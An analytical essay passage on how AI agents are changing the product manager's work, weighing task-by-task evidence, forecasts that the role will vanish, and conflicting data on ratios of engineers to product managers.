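**Drafting requirements.** AI can quickly turn notes into a tidy document, and McKinsey's trial suggests it saves a lot of time on this kind of writing. The effect on releases is probably small because designers and engineers still have to read the document, question it and build from it. But mistakes in requirements may now do more harm if agents write both the code and its tests from them, as at Itaú. Product managers might do well to use some of the time they save, perhaps half, to check the requirements.

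**Summarising customer feedback.** Most feedback is already in writing, so a product manager can check a claim in the summary against the original messages. Omissions are harder to spot. If 12 of 400 complaints about the checkout page come from screen-reader users and describe the most serious fault, a summary of the main themes may still leave them out. Bugaboo's research tool similarly tended to describe typical parents.

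Britto gives an invented telecoms example in which one customer asks for a dashboard, another for stronger controls and a third for automatic repairs. AI can identify the requests as related, but a product manager has to find out whether they come from the same problem, probably by talking to all three customers.

**Querying data.** *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes agents that help staff with A/B experiments, in which a company shows two versions of something to randomly chosen customers. Nearly half of the requests asked for an experiment's results, though the developers had hoped that the agents would automate decisions and invent ideas to test. In one case, an agent took ten minutes to find that a measure looked wrong because the system double-counted it on certain days.

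Most of the engineering effort went into making the results trustworthy, which is why the verdict depends on agreed definitions. If one table at the online shop counts refunded orders as completed payments but another doesn't, the agent may give a precise answer to the wrong question, and the product manager has no quick way to notice the error.

**Prototyping.** Figma's trial makes the evidence for a large change stronger here than for any other task in the table, although the participants had a finished picture to copy. *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (2025), based on interviews with 22 members of product teams, found that building software by describing it to an AI sped up revisions and let more people take part. The interviewees also reported unreliable code, too much reliance on AI and new tensions over who was responsible.

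A prototype built to learn what customers want can fail without harm. Once somebody decides to release it, an engineer has to check it, which offsets some of the time the product manager saved.

**Setting priorities.** AI can list options, gather evidence for each and argue against the favourite. The choice itself is hard to check, because the team never sees how the features it didn't build would have done. At Procter & Gamble, people with AI were worse than pairs without it at picking the best of their own ideas. Asking several AI advisers may not help much, since those that run on the same model may reason alike, as Britto warns.

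**Settling disagreements.** If the designer wants a shorter payment form and the finance team wants more checks against fraud, an AI can set out the drawbacks of each. But either side may have interests it hasn't written down, such as a target that affects someone's bonus, and both have to accept the result and act on it. No experiment covers this task, so its verdict is the least certain in the table.

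**Answering for results.** An AI can draft an explanation of why fewer customers completed their payments, but a company cannot hold it accountable by promoting it, dismissing it or trusting it less next time. If teams release more features with the same number of product managers, each manager will have more results to answer for.

### Forecasts that the role will disappear

The boldest forecast comes from Products That Count (2026), an organisation for product leaders, and the venture capital firm Mighty Capital. In a May 2026 report drawing on a survey of more than 1,500 product leaders, they predict that the product manager role "as we know it" will be obsolete by 2030, replaced by "product builders" who combine product management and engineering.

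According to the press release, the number of product builders rose tenfold in the past year, while the number of traditional product managers fell by 30%. These figures don't separate renamed jobs from lost ones. If a company renames its 20 product managers "product builders", it has 20 fewer traditional product managers even though nobody has left. A new job title can also grow tenfold from a very small starting number. The release also includes the claim that 12 product builders can now deliver 12 products where a team of 12 used to deliver one, but no evidence on whether customers use the 12 products.

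Mighty Capital invests in software companies and says its access to product leaders gives it an advantage in choosing them. Its founder also founded Products That Count. The release also cites the organisation's early predictions, including the rise of the chief product officer in its 2022 report. The growth it cites as proof took place between 2020 and 2022, so much of it had presumably happened before the report came out.

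Gartner (2026), which sells research and advice to companies, expects 60% of organisations to adopt smaller software teams by 2029. But its "tiny teams" still include a product manager, along with a designer and at least one engineer. If most companies used such teams, they would need more product managers per engineer than they have now.

In *AI and the Future of the Product Role*, Marty Cagan (2026), whose firm trains product teams, distinguishes three jobs that share the product manager title. He argues that product owners, who manage the list of work for engineers, are already losing their purpose as AI agents speed up delivery. He also expects companies to need fewer product managers who mainly coordinate a feature that someone else chose. He expects those who find out which problem to solve, and test solutions with customers before the team builds them, to matter more.

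Cagan's prediction fits the four tests, because coordination leaves written records that agents can use, while discovering a customer's problem often doesn't. The prediction also favours the way of working that his firm teaches, and he argues for it but gives no data on how many people work in each job.

### Deciding what to build becomes the scarce skill

Agents have made code less work to write, so the stages that still need people now limit what a team can release. If deciding what to build is one of these stages, product managers become more valuable. Jocca Torres, a consultant quoted in Mind the Product's *How is AI restructuring product teams?* (2026), says that engineers at several companies can now build options faster than product managers and leaders can decide which problems are worth solving. The app-store figures are consistent with this, since developers released far more new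 apps but use did not clearly increase.

A company could object that it no longer needs to decide. If ten checkout pages cost almost nothing, it can build all ten and let customers choose. The number of customers limits this. By a common rule of thumb, an experiment needs about

n = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

customers for each version, where p is the share who currently complete their payment and d is the smallest improvement worth detecting. If 60% complete it and the shop wants to detect a rise of one percentage point, n is 16 × 0.24 / 0.0001 = 38,400. Testing one new page against the old one takes 76,800 customers, and testing ten takes 422,400. A shop with 50,000 customers a week at the payment step would wait about a week and a half in the first case and more than eight weeks in the second. During those weeks it can't run other experiments on the same page without complicating the results,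 so somebody still has to pick the few versions that deserve a test.

Many decisions don't allow such experiments. A business that sells to 40 large companies has too few customers to run them, and it can't easily offer half of those customers a contract and then withdraw it.

### Engineers and designers take over the role

Alternatively, AI may help engineers and designers do the product manager's work themselves. The Procter & Gamble and Itaú cases suggest that one person with AI can do some of this work, at least in its early stages. Enrico Teotti, a consultant quoted by Mind the Product, worked on a team that shrank from eight developers to three. The ones who stayed understood the product and questioned both their colleagues and the AI.

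This could happen to a large extent in teams that build tools for engineers, where the engineer is a typical customer and already knows much of the context. It seems less likely for a hospital's booking system, where someone has to spend days with receptionists and negotiate with doctors. An engineer with AI could do that too, but she would then spend less time on engineering and would in effect be a product manager.

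Product managers may also take over some engineering. One participant in the Microsoft study expected the two jobs to converge and swap many of their responsibilities. For now, the pressure on product managers seems to be towards building. In a Mind the Product poll, 52% of respondents felt more pressure to spend time on execution, which appears to conflict with the idea that AI is freeing them to think about strategy.

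Both possibilities could come true in different companies. The table lists evidence that would help to tell them apart.

| Evidence | If deciding becomes scarce | If others absorb the role |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers per product manager in the same companies over time | Falls | Rises |
| Product managers' pay compared with engineers' | Rises | Falls |
| Who talks to customers and writes the briefs | Mostly product managers | Increasingly engineers and designers |
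| Results of teams that work without a product manager | Worse | About the same |

A company could test the claim in the last row by randomly choosing which teams keep a product manager, then comparing how many features meet their goals a year later in teams with and without one. It would have to set the goals beforehand and have someone outside the teams judge whether the features met them.

### Engineers per product manager

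Suppose eight engineers can build four features a month and one product manager can investigate four. AI agents let the engineers build six. If the company wants a product manager to investigate every feature, it needs 1.5 product managers, and the ratio falls from 8 engineers per product manager to about 5. If the engineers use AI to investigate three of the six themselves, the company needs 0.75 of a product manager, and the ratio rises to nearly 11.

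The available figures conflict on whether the ratio of engineers to product managers is rising or falling. SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) finds that each product manager at 12 large technology companies supports 22% more engineers than in 2019. These companies now hire 39% fewer product managers than in 2019, but only 11% fewer engineers. Early-stage startups hire 2% more product managers and 7% more engineers. SignalFire is an investment firm that uses its employment data to help the companies it backs.

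Job adverts suggest the opposite trend. In *State of the tech job market*, Rachitsky (2026) reports that openings for product managers at technology companies worldwide grew 56% from the start of 2023 to November 2026, compared with 43% for engineers. As a result, there were about 8% fewer engineering openings for each product management opening than at the start of 2023. In the United States, product managers' share of hiring across five core technology jobs rose from 16% in 2021 to 21%. Rachitsky writes for product managers and runs a job board, so he benefits from good news about their job market, but the data come from two outside companies.

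Openings are a poor measure of jobs. A vacancy that stays open for a year can be counted every month, and Rachitsky's own figures show that hiring of product managers has been flat or falling. He thinks companies struggle to find good candidates. They may also have raised their requirements or left up adverts they don't intend to fill. Growth in openings has slowed too. Rachitsky (2026), in *State of the product job market in early 2026*, put them 75% above their 2023 low in March, the same figure he gave in November.

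Headcounts look worse. Mind the Product's *What the data tells us about tech and PM lay offs* (2026) reports that American technology companies employed 28% fewer product managers in June 2026 than at the 2022 peak. Pandemic over-hiring probably explains some of this fall. It probably also explains some of the rising ratio at large companies, where managers of every kind now supervise more people.

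Comparing companies of different sizes can also mislead. In TIME's *What AI's Impact on Engineering Tells Us*, a former Google team leader contrasts the AI company Gamma, which has about three engineers per product manager, with companies like Google, where eight to ten was normal. Pave's *R&D Team Structure Benchmarks* (2024), which covers more than 233,000 employees at 4,195 companies, suggests that this ratio rises with company size, so a small company would have a lower one even without AI. Gamma's low ratio therefore may not be evidence that decision-making has become scarce.

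Even reliable figures on the ratio of engineers to product managers would need careful interpretation. If a company with 80 engineers and 10 product managers dismisses 20 engineers, the ratio falls from 8 to 6, even though the company values product managers no more than before. The best available study design would follow the same companies before and after they adopt agents, as Chen and Stratton did for code and review, and would count people by the work they do, so that product managers whose titles change stay in the data.
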